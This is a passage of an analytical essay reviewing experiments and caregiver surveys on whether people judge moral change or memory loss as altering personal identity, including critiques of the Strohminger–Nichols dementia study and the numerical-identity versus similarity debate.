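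The average was 3.26 when Phineas became cruel and 2.61 when he became kind, so people were more inclined to see a new person after a moral decline. But both averages are on Art's side of the midpoint, so even those who read about the decline did not, on the whole, think that Phineas was gone. Tobia suggests that "Gage is no longer Gage" may be hyperbole, like "I am not myself today". Schwenkler and colleagues later retested his finding in *One—But Not the Same*.

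Tobia found a similar difference with Parfit's young Russian, but that experiment has a flaw that the Gage experiment doesn't. He reversed the story for half of his 140 participants, so that a young man who wants to keep his land comes to want to give it to the peasants. The average was 3.63 for the original story and 2.85 for the reversed one. But here Art and Bart also disagreed about whether the wife must keep her promise, and so about who would get the land. In the original story the peasants get it if Bart is right, and in the reversed story they get it if Art is right. Participants who merely wanted the peasants to have the land would have produced the same difference, whatever they thought about identity.

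Many psychologists explain the asymmetry by saying that people tend to believe everyone has a "true self", a deeper self that makes them who they are and is morally good. Heiphetz, Strohminger and colleagues (2018) mention that adults were more inclined to see a good characteristic, such as thinking dishonest business practices wrong, as part of someone's true self. On this view, a cruel man who becomes kind is showing a goodness he always had, while a kind man who becomes cruel has lost it.

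Tobia finds the same pattern in how people read the novel *Flowers for Algernon*. An operation turns Charlie Gordon, who is intellectually disabled, into a brilliant man, but his intelligence later fades. One commentator wrote that the gain brought out Charlie's real identity, while another described the decline as a moment of death. But Charlie ends up much as he began, so it is odd to say that he survived the first change and not the second. These readers were responding to changes in intelligence, so a preference for improvement may not be specific to morality. In a later paper, *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics*, Tobia reports that the direction of a change also affects people's ethical judgments about cases involving the brain.

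The direction of change alone can't explain why morality matters more than memory in these judgments. Jim gets worse whether he loses his conscience or his memories, yet readers treated the two losses differently. Improvements can also get very high ratings of identity change, as the cure for psychopathy did in the pill study. Someone who believes the true self is good could reply that memories aren't part of it, so losing them doesn't change it. But then the assumption that the true self is moral explains most of the difference, and the direction of change adds only a little.

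### What people expect to happen to them

In the first study in *Personal change and the continuity of the self* (Molouki and Bartels, 2017), 292 participants rated changes in 40 of their own characteristics on a scale from 0 ("really be myself") to 100 ("not at all be myself"). When the question did not say whether a characteristic would get better or worse, changes in moral characteristics averaged 63 and changes in memories 26. Across all categories, worsening averaged 50 and improvement 27. This difference was largest for morality and personality, as one would expect if people think of their true selves as good.

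In the second study, which looked at expectations, 299 people picked the characteristics they most expected to improve, stay the same and worsen, then imagined all three outcomes for their top choices. The average rating was 72 when people imagined a decline in a characteristic they had expected to stay the same, but 39 when they had expected the decline. An unexpected improvement could also be disruptive. When people imagined an improvement in a characteristic they had expected to worsen, the average was 43, which was not statistically different from the 39 for the expected decline.

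This bears on memory, because people expect their memories to fade. Participants expected 76 per cent of the memory items they picked to worsen, compared with 15 per cent of the moral items. They expected most of the other moral items to stay the same. So people may still feel like themselves as their memory fades partly because they expected it to. In a fourth study, expectations still had an effect after the researchers controlled for the kind of characteristic and how good people thought it already was. Expectations can't explain Jim's case, though, since nobody expects to forget his whole life in a car accident.

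The result seems to conflict with the 2014 paper, where participants thought that rare changes altered an old friend less than common ones. But the two studies measured different things. A man may know, for example, that many people become less honest with age and still be sure that he won't.

Molouki, Chen and colleagues propose in *How personal theories of the self shape beliefs about identity continuity* that people have theories about how their traits cause one another and about how they will develop. On their account, a change disrupts identity when it conflicts with those theories.

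### Oneself, children and other countries

Later studies found little evidence that memory counts for more when people judge themselves, as Strohminger and Nichols suspected it might. Participants in the study with Chris gave almost the same ratings for him as for themselves, and Molouki and Bartels found a large lead for morality in judgments of oneself. *Putting your money where your self is* mentions a study in which Nunner-Winkler asked people which changes would make them see themselves as a different person. Ideas about right and wrong and being male or female mattered a good deal, while money and appearance generally mattered less.

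All of these people were predicting how a change would feel. Strohminger accepts that someone who actually lost all memory of his own life might feel completely different from his earlier self, as William James supposed in the nineteenth century. She also points out that this is hard to measure, because you have to remember what you were like before to say whether you have changed.

In their 2018 study, Heiphetz and colleagues compared children aged 8 to 10 with two groups of adults. The children thought that changing a widely shared moral belief, such as the belief that hitting is wrong, would change a person more than changing a controversial one, such as whether it is wrong to tell a lie to be kind. The experiment also included memories, but Strohminger mentions only other beliefs and preferences when summarizing the children's answers. The comparison between kinds of moral belief is therefore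 not evidence that children rank morality above memory.

Hindu participants in India rated moral traits as more likely than other mental traits to move with a soul into a new body. According to Strohminger, Tibetan Buddhists gave moral traits the same priority, although their religion denies that there is a lasting self. The ranking is therefore hard to attribute to a Western or Christian idea of the soul. But these participants judged which traits would follow a soul, which is a different question from whether a neighbour with a brain injury is still the same person. Heiphetz and colleagues expect relationships to count for even more in communal societies, but all their participants lived in the United States.

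Most attempts to replicate the basic effect have succeeded, including Feldman and Wong's, but not all. *The moral self and moral duties* reports "mixed results". In its first study, losing one's conscience disrupted identity more than losing all one's memories, both on rating scales and when participants had to say which of two patients was someone's real partner after a body switch. However, the paper's direct ratings of identity did not consistently show this pattern. Results may vary because researchers disagree about which traits are moral. Some have counted conscientiousness as a moral trait, while Chen and colleagues classified reliability as a personality trait.

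### A memory that many other things depend on

Another of the stories by Chen and colleagues is about Henry, whose parents taught him to be honest and praised him when he was. He remembers this well, and his memories of it have made him honest, rather naive and rich in close friends. Suppose he loses those memories. What the explanations predict depends on what else he loses:

| Explanation | Henry stays honest and keeps his friends | Henry becomes dishonest and loses his friends |
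|---|---|---|
| Relationships | Little change in identity | Large change |
| Causal centrality | Large change, because the memories had three links | Larger still, because other linked traits have gone too |
| Good true self | Little change, because he is no worse a man | Large change, because he is a worse man |

All three explanations predict a large change if Henry loses his honesty and friendships along with his memories, so that case can't tell us which one is right. They disagree about the case where Henry forgets his parents' lessons but still lives by them. The experiment with Jack and Henry tested roughly this kind of case, since each candidate lacked one trait and kept the others, and participants' choices favoured causal centrality. But participants had to choose between two candidates, and someone could choose the one who still had his memories while thinking the other was obviously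 Henry too. Asking participants to rate each candidate separately would show whether losing such a memory makes a large difference or only enough to break a tie.

Henry's age should matter too, if Molouki and Bartels are right about expectations. At eighty he may have long expected his childhood memories to fade, and losing them should then leave him feeling more like himself than losing them in an accident at thirty would.

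## Experiments on what people mean by "the same person"

Suppose that Jim, the accountant in the transplant story, borrowed five thousand dollars before his accident. A reader who learns that he has lost his conscience may disagree that he is "still Jim", but would hardly expect the bank to write off the loan, even though a different person would owe the bank nothing. *Nothing Personal* (Starmans and Bloom, 2018) argued from cases like this that many experiments on identity fail to separate numerical identity from similarity. On this view, participants who deny that Jim is the same person mean only that he is now very different.

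They illustrated the point with Bob, who at 20 is generous and kind to animals but later becomes a psychopath who robs stores and kicks dogs. People may well say that Bob is not the same person, and they might also say this about a friend who has come back from a life-changing semester abroad.

The objection applies to some of the five studies in the 2014 paper more than others. *Proper names, rigidity, and empirical studies on judgments of identity across transformations* (Dranseika, Dagys and Berniūnas) distinguishes studies that ask whether someone is still the same individual from studies that tell participants to assume so. Three of the five told them to assume it, by describing a man whose soul had moved to a new body, a man who had been reincarnated, or an old friend met again after 40 years. These three can show which traits people consider most central to someone, but not which changes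 would end his existence. The pill study used a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, which suits similarity better than numerical identity, since numerical identity has no degrees. The dispute is therefore largely about what readers meant in the remaining study, Jim's story.

### Does a man who turns bad cease to exist?

De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity*, accepted the distinction but denied that similarity could explain the ratings. They reversed Bob's story so that a man who robs stores and kicks dogs becomes extremely nice. Bob changes by the same amount in both versions, so people rating only similarity should rate them alike. Instead, people consistently say that the improved Bob is still the same person. The researchers attribute this to the belief that everyone has a good true self, so that the improved Bob has "found himself"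 while the Bob who turned bad is no longer there.

Starmans and Bloom replied in *If You Become Evil, Do You Die?*, where their answer to the title's question was "plainly 'no'". They accepted that people react differently to the two Bobs and that belief in a good true self explains why. But they argued that this shows only that people see improvement as a smaller transformation, because they think some of the goodness was already there. A thing can sometimes exist without its most important feature. Tone may be the most important thing about a piano, for example, but a piano that loses its tone still exists.

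Another finding is harder to explain if "the same person" just means "very similar". De Freitas and colleagues cite their own mediation analyses, in which participants' beliefs about a morally good essence accounted for their judgments of identity, but their judgments of similarity did not. Even so, participants may not have been judging numerical identity, because the phrase could have a third meaning, such as having kept what is best in oneself.

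The two sides also disagreed about how literally to take what families say. De Freitas and colleagues think that when people called Phineas Gage "no longer Gage", they felt that the man they loved had gone and left a shell behind. They think relatives of people with degenerative brain diseases feel the same way. Starmans and Bloom, like Tobia, take the remark about Gage as a figure of speech. They accept that severe dementia may end a person's existence while the body survives, so their claim is about moral change and doesn't extend to every brain disease.

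De Freitas and colleagues reply that passports and taxes follow legal identity, which stays with a living body and its history whatever people feel about the person. They compare this to Capgras syndrome, in which a patient believes that an impostor has replaced someone close to him, but might admit that the "person" is still there in a superficial sense. Starmans and Bloom respond that legal identity depends partly on intuitions about who someone is. If surgeons put Fred's brain into the body of Bob, who has died, we would give the person who looks like Bob a new name and new papers, but nobody proposes doing this for a man who has become cruel.

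This seems to me the better argument, though it depends on a guess about what the law would do. Fiction also supports it. Macbeth starts as an honoured soldier and ends as a murderer of children, yet audiences don't think a different man has replaced him. But examples chosen by one side can't show what thousands of participants meant, so researchers looked for questions that would separate the two senses.

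### Proper names and two Lithuanian phrases

Lithuanian has separate phrases for two senses of the English "the same". *Tas pats* means the same individual, and *toks pats*, when contrasted with it, means the same in qualities. Berniūnas and Dranseika (2016), in *Folk concepts of person and identity*, used this distinction to re-examine Nichols and Bruno's claim that people consider memory and other psychological links necessary for identity. According to *The moral self and moral duties*, when the researchers made the two senses explicit, Lithuanian participants were significantly more likely to agree that someone who had lost his memories was still the same person.

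The objection therefore weakens the evidence for Locke's view as well as for the moral-self effect. If English speakers who insisted on keeping their memories were also thinking partly of similarity, neither set of experiments shows what people think numerical identity requires.

Berniūnas and Dranseika also argue that people can regard someone as the same individual without regarding him as a person any more. One of their cases is a man in a persistent vegetative state after a car accident. His family might doubt that he is still a person in the full sense, but not that he is the same man. Researchers who ask participants whether someone is "the same person" may therefore mix up two judgments: whether he is still a person and whether he is still the same individual.

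In this part of their work, they assumed that participants' use of a name shows what those participants think about identity. In the paper on proper names, they and Dagys gave reasons to doubt that assumption. Researchers who rely on names sometimes appeal to the philosopher Saul Kripke, who held that a proper name is a "rigid designator", a term that picks out the same individual in every possible situation. If "Jim" works like that, anyone who denies that the patient is Jim is saying that the patient is a different individual.

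But people also use names to describe. A visitor who complains that Las Vegas isn't Vegas any more still knows which city he is in. He means that it has lost the qualities he associates with the name. Dranseika and colleagues conclude that the inference works only if the participants take the name to be used rigidly, which Kripke's theory can't establish even if it is correct. In the best-known experiment on the moral-self effect, participants rated whether the patient was "still Jim", so this criticism applies to it directly.

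Dranseika later worked with Nichols and Strohminger, who had first reported the effect. In *Which kind of sameness?* (2023), they developed a new Lithuanian task and applied it to changes in moral capacities. INCET's *New paper co-authored by Vilius Dranseika*, an announcement from an ethics centre at the Jagiellonian University, reports their conclusion that people who call a morally altered person dramatically different mean that he is "qualitatively transformed, but numerically intact". This is close to what Starmans and Bloom had argued five years earlier, and it carries extra weight because it challenges Nichols and Strohminger's own earlier interpretation of the effect.

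### Counting the people in the story

English speakers can also express numerical identity without the word "same". Anyone who says that Reid's general was flogged as a boy implies that the boy and the general are one man. *One—But Not the Same* (2022), by Schwenkler, Byrd, Lambert and Taylor, relied on this in two studies with preregistered predictions.

In the first study, participants read one of Tobia's two stories about Phineas, with the added detail that he grew up in Brooklyn. As in the original, they sided with Art, who thinks Phineas is the same man but changed, or Bart, who thinks he is a new person. They then answered new questions about how many people are in the story apart from Art, Bart and the doctors, whether the man after the accident was born in Brooklyn, and whether he was originally kind (or cruel) before an accident changed him.

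Tobia's result replicated. Among the 268 participants analysed, the average rating was 3.32 when Phineas became cruel and 2.65 when he became kind, with higher ratings meaning closer agreement with Bart. On the new questions, however, the direction of the change made no difference. When Phineas became cruel, 92.0 per cent of participants counted one person in the story, compared with 93.1 per cent when he became kind. In both cases, participants also agreed strongly that the man had been born in Brooklyn and that one man had changed from one kind of character to the other.

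So Bart's wording, that the original Phineas "does not exist anymore", did not ensure that participants would take him literally, as Tobia wanted. Some could lean towards Bart because they thought he was right about how much Phineas had changed, while still believing that there had only ever been one man.

For the second study, the researchers adapted Jim's story and made it easier for participants to see a new person. The original said that the patient "has lost his moral conscience", which implies that he is the man who used to have it. They wrote instead that he "has no moral conscience", and changed the memory version in the same way. The analysis covered 171 participants, each of whom read one version:

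| | Mind unchanged | No memories | No conscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He is still Jim" (1 = strongly agree, 7 = strongly disagree) | 1.93 | 2.73 | 3.22 |
| "He was born in Chicago" (same scale) | 1.23 | 1.22 | 1.14 |
| Counted one person in the story | 86.0% | 90.9% | 93.2% |

Only the answers about "still Jim" depended reliably on what had happened to him. The patient without a conscience scored furthest from Jim, as in 2014, but the gap between him and the patient without memories was about half the original size, relative to the spread of answers, and could have been due to chance (p = .12). Schwenkler and colleagues point out that a gap in the same direction doesn't refute the earlier result. The bottom row matters more for their argument. Participants were slightly more likely to count one person when Jim had no conscience than when his mind was unchanged, though that difference was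 not reliable either.

These questions also have weaknesses. Both stories describe a patient who survives an operation, which encourages readers to assume he is the same man throughout. A participant who believed that a new person now occupied Jim's body might still answer "born in Chicago", meaning that the body was born there. Neither study included a case in which most people would think one individual had been replaced by another, so it's hard to know whether the questions could have detected a belief that numerical identity had changed.

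Finlay and Starmans (2022) helped fill that gap with four experiments involving 2,446 participants. They used simple intuitions about objects to teach people the two senses of "same", then asked which sense applied when a person changed. In the first two experiments, they found that the intuitions reported in earlier research were best understood as judgments of similarity.

The other two experiments showed that people do sometimes judge that one individual has replaced another. Most participants thought that numerical identity had changed when a person's soul or entire brain was replaced with someone else's. In one of the stories, described by De Freitas and Rips (2024) in *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?*, a man called Tom has severe brain damage and receives brain tissue from someone who has died. Most participants agreed that his identity had changed if he received 100 per cent of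 the donor's tissue, but not if he received 75 per cent.

Tom's case suggests a much stricter threshold for a change of identity than the ratings of moral change would. A man with three quarters of another person's brain is presumably very different from the man he was, but most people still took him to be Tom. De Freitas and Rips think that participants may have located identity in the body as well as in the mind. That would also explain why a substantial minority denied that identity had changed even after a complete replacement. Still, these participants accepted in principle that one person could take another's place, so the low numbers for moral change can't simply mean that they found the idea too strange.

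### A third sense of "the same person"

"Similarity" may not cover everything people mean. In *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts*, Knobe imagines Phineas going to the bank after his accident. A clerk couldn't plausibly refuse him his money on the ground that he isn't Phineas. He obviously is Phineas in one sense, so Knobe finds it puzzling that people ever deny it, and asks what they could mean.

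Schwenkler and colleagues mention a proposal that ideas about who someone is can both describe a person and set a standard, as the idea of a father does. A man who has ignored his children all their lives is their father, yet people may say that he was never a real father to them. Similarly, the cruel Phineas might still be Phineas for the bank's purposes but fall short of who Phineas "truly" was. This would explain why belief in a good essence predicts answers better than overall similarity does, without implying that anyone thinks Phineas has died.

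"The same person" may also refer to a person's own understanding of who he is, or its meaning may shift with the conversation. Schwenkler and colleagues say that their results don't decide between these views. Urminsky and Bartels think that most people don't usually have only numerical identity in mind when they consider identity over time. The tests make it unlikely that people think moral change replaces one individual with another, but they leave open whether the ratings reflect plain similarity or a judgment about the person's true self.

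### Duties to a partner without a conscience

In *The moral self and moral duties* (2020), Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu tried to defend part of the original claim by asking what people would do. They start from special obligations, the duties people have to someone because of their relationship. A daughter has obligations to her mother that she doesn't have to a stranger, and they remain if her mother changes jobs or colours her hair. If participants think that someone who loses their morals is no longer the person they knew, they should feel that these obligations have weakened. If they are judging only how similar the person is to before, Everett and colleagues argue, their sense of duty should stay the same.

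In the first study, 290 participants each chose someone close to them, such as a parent, partner or friend (the paper calls all of them "partners"). They then read that a mad scientist had kidnapped this person and swapped the person's brain with a stranger's. In the control version, the patient with the partner's brain thinks and acts just as the partner did. In the other versions, both patients have lost either all their memories or their moral conscience. The police rescue the patients, who then fall ill, and there is only enough of the cure for one. Participants said which patient, if either, was their partner and which they would save.

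The second study, which the researchers preregistered, had 288 participants and different stakes. The patients would become progressively sicker, and the participant could take one home and give up work to look after him or her until death. The doctors stressed that there was no obligation to do so. The table shows how many participants answered "neither":

| | No psychological change | Loss of memories | Loss of morals |
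|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: neither patient is my partner | 18% | 32% | 40% |
| Study 1: would save neither | 7% | 5% | 23% |
| Study 2: neither patient is my partner | 26% | 31% | 33% |
| Study 2: would care for neither | 16% | 28% | 32% |

In the moral-loss group, 23 per cent of participants would save neither patient, a share reliably different from those in the other two groups. Other results in the first study were less clear. Participants thought it less wrong to sacrifice the patient with their partner's brain after a moral loss than when nothing had changed, but the comparison with memory loss just missed significance (p = .068). When asked directly whom they had a duty to protect, the memory-loss and moral-loss groups did not differ reliably.

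The published identity ratings for this study also need care because two statements about them conflict. The paper first reports a reliable gap between the control version and memory loss, with a t value of 3.78 (t compares the size of a gap with the variation expected by chance). It then reports that the same gap was not reliable, with a t value of 1.48. The larger value probably belongs to the gap between memory loss and moral loss, because only then does the paper's conclusion that conscience counted for more than memory make sense. The two values add up to 5.26, close to the 5.31 for the control version against moral loss, as expected if the average for memory loss lies between the other two. The sum would be the same if the values were swapped, so it can't show which value belongs to which gap.

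In the second study, identity ratings did not differ reliably between the three groups (p = .23), yet participants felt less of a duty to care for a patient who had lost either memories or morals than for one whose mind was unchanged. This casts some doubt on the claim that duties track identity, although a real difference in identity judgments may have been too small to detect. The result gives no support to the idea that people felt less obliged because they saw a different person.

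In the first study too, people's judgments about identity and duty differed. After memory loss, 32 per cent said that neither patient was their partner, but only 5 per cent would save neither. So at least 27 per cent of the memory-loss group would save a patient despite saying that neither was their partner. Most people would think that someone should get the only dose of a cure even if both dying patients were strangers.

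This makes the 23 per cent hard to explain by a change of identity alone. Suppose losing his conscience had turned your husband into a stranger. You would have lost your special obligation to him, but you would still have the ordinary duty to save a stranger's life when it costs you nothing. Participants who would save neither patient were withholding even that. (Some may just have wanted to avoid the choice, but then the answer should have been about as common in the other groups.)

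A simpler explanation is that people feel fewer duties towards someone without a conscience, whoever he is. They may think that he will hurt others or that he doesn't deserve the cure. The story encouraged this by saying that neither patient showed any emotion when the scientist threatened to torture the people they used to care about, who for many participants would have included themselves. You can think you owe much less to a man who would watch you being tortured and still be certain that he is the man you married, just as people end friendships over far smaller betrayals without thinking that the friend has been replaced.

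Everett and colleagues' prediction for the similarity view was therefore too strict. If duties depend partly on how someone treats others, a change in his character can weaken them even though he is numerically the same person. To separate the explanations, researchers could add a case in which the husband has never had a conscience. If participants feel as little duty to him as to a husband who has lost his conscience, a change of identity isn't needed to explain the result. Researchers could also ask about obligations that don't depend on whether someone is likeable or safe, such as repaying the loan in Jim's case. Everett and colleagues suggest that future work ask a similar question, whether people would still hold the stranger responsible for a crime committed before the operation if he had since lost his memories or his conscience.

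Practical questions are not a perfect guide to numerical identity either. De Freitas and Rips describe a study by Protzko and colleagues in which surgeons exchange the brains of Jane and Anne. Most participants thought that both the person with Jane's brain and the person with her body could use the gym membership Jane had paid for. Two people can't both be numerically Jane, so these participants were either being generous or not using a strict idea of identity. The same caution applies to questions about passports and debts. Still, practical questions can make people think harder. De Freitas and Rips asked participants to imagine splitting into two copies. Participants were less inclined to treat both copies as the original once they understood the practical commitments, such as both copies sharing a bedroom with the original's spouse.

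### Parfit and degrees of sameness

Everett and colleagues also have a reply that doesn't depend on their data. They doubt that anyone can completely separate similarity from personal identity. They suggest that statutes of limitations seem to exist partly because an offender may no longer resemble the person who committed the crime, although he is numerically the same person. They also appeal to Parfit's view that what matters is psychological connectedness, which comes in degrees. If people who say "not the same person" are judging how much of someone's psychology has lasted, they may be judging something close to what Parfit thought mattered.

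The reply is right that Parfit gives researchers a reason to care about judgments of degree. On Parfit's view, a man who has lost his conscience may be numerically the same person and yet have lost much of what made his survival worth wanting. If so, proving that participants were not judging numerical identity would not answer the more important question of how much of what matters in survival he has kept.

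But Parfit distinguishes numerical identity from similarity. His argument about the divided brain depends on separating identity from the relation that matters. So we can't use his view to treat a similarity rating as evidence about numerical identity, which the moral-self effect was originally supposed to be about.

Connectedness also differs from similarity, because it requires direct links between someone's earlier and later mental states. Another accountant in Chicago might happen to be as honest, patient and fond of jazz as Jim was before his accident. He could be more similar to the old Jim than Jim now is, but he would have no psychological connection to him. Within one life, similarity and connectedness usually go together, because if a man is honest at 30 and at 60, his honesty has normally persisted. Ratings of similarity may therefore be a fair substitute for ratings of connectedness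 in ordinary cases. Jim's case doesn't test this substitute as well as it could, because it doesn't include a second person who resembles Jim but shares none of his history.

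## Surveys of relatives: frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease and ALS

A woman whose husband has dementia can observe how a change in his mind affects the rest of him, rather than having to imagine it. In *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) surveyed 248 people, most of them in roughly her position, about whether the patient still seemed like the same person. They concluded that relatives feel they have lost someone mainly when the patient's moral character changes, and that memory loss has "no measurable impact". Their evidence is fairly strong for the effect of moral change but much weaker for the claim that memory loss has none.

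### Four questions about the patient

Strohminger and Nichols recruited volunteers through online support groups for patients' friends and families. Of those who finished the survey, 76 described someone with FTD, 114 someone with AD and 58 someone with ALS. Another 66 people started the survey but didn't finish it, and the dropout rate was similar for each disease. About three quarters of the volunteers were the patient's spouse or partner, 85 per cent were women, and most saw the patient every day. The volunteers had first noticed symptoms eight years earlier on average, so many of the AD patients were probably well past the early stage, when memory loss is often the main problem.

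Four questions concerned identity, and a fifth about daily functioning served as a check on how severe the illness was. The table gives the average answers:

| Question | ALS | AD | FTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the patient still the same person underneath? (1 = not at all, 5 = completely) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
| Do you still know who the patient is? (1 = not at all, 5 = completely) | 4.59 | 3.77 | 3.41 |
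| How deep are the changes? (0 = superficial, 100 = they change who the person is) | 54.0 | 75.1 | 80.6 |
| Does the patient ever seem like a stranger? (1 = never, 4 = all the time) | 1.41 | 2.02 | 2.30 |
| How much has the illness impaired daily functioning? (higher = more) | 4.05 | 3.81 | 3.92 |

On all four identity questions, relatives reported the most change in people with FTD and the least in people with ALS. But the FTD average of 2.99 is almost exactly the middle of the scale, so these relatives did not, on the whole, feel that the person they knew had gone. All four questions also refer to "the patient" as someone who has lived through the changes, so they measure how much his relatives think he has changed, not whether a new individual has taken his place.

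Strohminger and Nichols combined the four answers and compared the diseases in pairs. They report the gaps as values of *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of answers. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, *d* also tells us how often a randomly chosen relative from one group would report more identity change than one from the other:

| Comparison | *d* | How often the first disease gets the higher rating |
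|---|---|---|
| FTD and ALS | 1.54 | about 86% |
| AD and ALS | 1.05 | about 77% |
| FTD and AD | 0.45 | about 62% |

The last column would read 50 per cent if there were no difference between the diseases. The gap is smallest between the two dementias, the comparison that bears most directly on whether character or memory matters more. Relatives of AD patients answered very differently from relatives of ALS patients, though we would have expected similar answers if AD affected only memory and memory didn't matter to identity.

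The severity check doesn't fully explain this gap either. All three groups were about equally impaired in daily functioning, but a man with ALS may need help with his shirt because his hands no longer work, while a man with AD may need it because he no longer knows which arm goes where. So the relatives of AD patients may have reported more identity change because the disease affected more of the patient's mind, regardless of which part.

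Strohminger and Nichols proposed instead that AD also changes moral character, though less typically than FTD does. Comparing diagnoses can't test this, because each diagnosis involves several symptoms. They needed to compare patients who differed in moral change but were otherwise alike.

### Separating the symptoms

Relatives rated the severity of each symptom on a list for the patient's disease. They also rated how much the patient had changed on 64 traits, from −2 (shows the trait much less) to 2 (much more). Strohminger and Nichols had already asked 113 other people how closely each trait was related to morality. Of these traits, the researchers used the 15 rated most moral, such as honesty, loyalty and compassion, and the 15 rated least moral, such as curiosity, humour and intelligence.

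They analysed the answers with structural equation models. Given enough patients, these models can estimate how closely each kind of change is associated with perceived identity change when the other changes are held constant. Suppose two husbands have become equally forgetful, but only one has also become dishonest. If the dishonest man seems more of a stranger to his wife than the other man does to his, dishonesty may be the reason.

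A structural equation model does this and can also estimate qualities that no single question captures. A relative might tick the wrong box for honesty or understand humility differently from other people, but such errors should partly cancel out over 15 ratings. The researchers therefore used what the moral ratings had in common as their measure of moral change, and did the same with the non-moral traits and the four identity questions.

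The coefficient for moral change was 0.73. This means that if two patients are alike on everything else in the model, but one has changed morally by one standard deviation more than the other (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average), his relative will tend to rate his identity change 0.73 standard deviations higher.

| Change in the patient | All three diseases (248 relatives) | FTD only (76) | AD only (114) |
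|---|---|---|---|
| Moral change | 0.73 (p < .001) | 0.80 (p = .002) | 0.52 (p < .001) |
| Memory loss | −0.03 (p = .63) | −0.10 (p = .41) | 0.28 (p = .097) |
| Language difficulties (aphasia) | 0.15 (p = .01) | −0.08 (p = .60) | −0.01 (p = .92) |
| Depression | 0.03 (p = .50) | not in the model | 0.11 (p = .22) |
| Non-moral traits | −0.01 (p = .96) | not in the model | not in the model |

(For AD, the article's text gives the moral coefficient as 0.56, but its table has 0.517 and its diagram 0.52, so 0.56 is probably a slip.)

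Moral change was clearly the best predictor in every model. Together, the predictors in the pooled model, which also included movement difficulties and the length of the illness, accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in perceived identity change. Relatives rated moral and non-moral traits in the same way, so the format of the questions can't explain why moral change was the better predictor. A wife may notice that her husband has stopped being funny, but if we already know how much he has changed morally, his loss of humour doesn't help us predict whether he seems like a different person to her.

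Language was the only other reliable predictor, and only in the pooled model. Strohminger and Nichols suggest that being able to express oneself may be part of how others recognise a person. In *Caregiver Experience with Frontotemporal Degeneration (FTD)*, Kane, Dodge and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,246 past and current carers and found that changes in language, personality, mood and behaviour distressed them most. This distress is not a judgment about identity, since a wife can be very upset that her husband can't find his words and still have no doubt about who he is.

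### Does memory loss make no difference?

The claim that memory loss doesn't affect how others see a patient's identity has spread beyond the article. The Association for Psychological Science titled its press release about the survey *How Others See Our Identity Depends on Moral Traits, Not Memory*. But the AD model, which included the most careful measure of memory, doesn't support "not memory". Relatives of AD patients rated several kinds of memory loss, and the researchers combined five of them: memory for lived events, the meanings of words and concepts, personally meaningful information, general information about the world, and things the patient knew before the illness. The coefficient for this combined measure was 0.28, more than half the size of the coefficient for moral change.

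The estimated effect of memory loss was not statistically significant, but that doesn't mean there was no effect. The estimate and its p-value imply a plausible range from about −0.05 to 0.61, which runs from no effect to a larger effect than the one estimated for moral change. A sample of 114 relatives was too small to distinguish between these possibilities. Strohminger and Nichols also entered the memory items separately, and none had a reliable effect. But when items overlap this much, their individual effects are hard to separate, so all of them can be nonsignificant even if memory matters.

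The pooled result is better evidence for their claim. It is based on 248 relatives, and its coefficient of −0.03 has a plausible range of only about −0.14 to 0.09. Taken at face value, that range is consistent with a small effect of memory loss at most.

The pooled model may understate the effect of memory loss. The researchers had 15 ratings of moral change but entered memory loss as a single number. Errors in a single rating don't cancel out, and they usually make a real effect look smaller. It is also unclear what that number measured. Relatives of FTD and ALS patients rated one item called amnesia, while relatives of AD patients had only the separate memory items, and Strohminger and Nichols don't explain in the article how they turned these into one score. Such errors could shrink a coefficient of 0.28 a good deal, though they would not normally reduce it to zero.

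Another problem is that the model pooled the diseases without including diagnosis as a variable. People with FTD tend to have better memories than people with AD, and relatives of people with FTD reported the most identity change. If some feature of FTD that the model left out, such as compulsive behaviour, also makes patients seem like strangers, the model will underestimate how much identity change goes with memory loss.

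Memory loss might also matter by changing how a patient treats people. Suppose a man with AD forgets that his wife had an operation last week and complains that dinner is late. She may rate him as less compassionate and less grateful, and the model will then attribute her sense that he has changed to moral change. The coefficient for memory measures only the effect that remains when moral change is held constant, so memory's whole effect, which includes cases like this one, could be larger.

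The survey supports the claim that moral change predicts perceived identity change better than memory loss does, at least in the pooled data. It doesn't show that relatives are indifferent to memory loss. In AD, the disease in which memory loss is most typical, memory loss could have anything from no effect to a large effect on perceived identity.

### Conscience, apathy and warmth

The FTD model has the highest coefficient for moral change, 0.80, but for this model Strohminger and Nichols measured moral change with four symptoms instead of the 15 traits. The symptoms were antisocial behaviour, apathy, reduced empathy and a loss of social inhibitions. Apathy is a surprising choice, because in their transplant story from the year before, losing one's desires was a separate, non-moral change. They included it because patients who scored high on the other three symptoms tended to score high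 on apathy too, but that correlation doesn't show that apathy is a moral failing. They got the same result when they replaced the four symptoms with the 15 moral traits, so their conclusion doesn't depend on how they classified apathy.

Relatives may have been responding to the loss of someone's love more than to the loss of his principles, because the survey had no separate measure of affection. They rated "decreased empathy and warmth towards others" as a single item, and of the four symptoms it was the most closely tied to the combined measure. A wife who reports less warmth may mean that her husband no longer hugs her or asks about her day. Several of the 15 traits are ambiguous in the same way, because she is often the person to whom he is or isn't loyal, generous and grateful. Cases in which a man starts cheating on his taxes but is as tender as ever at home, or stays scrupulously honest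 but stops caring about his family, would help to separate the two losses.

This would fit the proposal that moral change matters because it damages relationships. It fits less well with the experiments in which participants reacted to a stranger's loss of conscience, since they had no relationship with the stranger.

The FTD results have technical weaknesses too. Poor attention, blunted emotions and agitation correlated so strongly with the moral symptoms that Strohminger and Nichols left them out of the model, so within FTD they could not tell whether relatives were reacting to moral decline or to blunted emotions. They did include these symptoms in the AD model, where none had a reliable effect. The FTD model also fits the relatives' answers rather poorly. Its comparative fit index, which approaches 1 as the fit improves, was .833, while researchers usually want at least .90. The pooled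 model scored .894 and the AD model .905. Strohminger and Nichols cite a recommended minimum of 200 people for this kind of analysis, but they had only 76 for the FTD model.

Every model is limited because the same relative rated both the patient's morals and his identity in one sitting, and nobody else assessed his conduct. A woman who already feels that her husband is a stranger may judge his past behaviour more harshly and rate him lower on loyalty and mercy, so the coefficients may partly reflect her overall feeling about him. The near-zero result for non-moral traits is some reassurance, because a general sense of loss might lower those ratings too, but resentment would probably affect "loyal" more than "artistic".

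### Which goes first, the person or the marriage?

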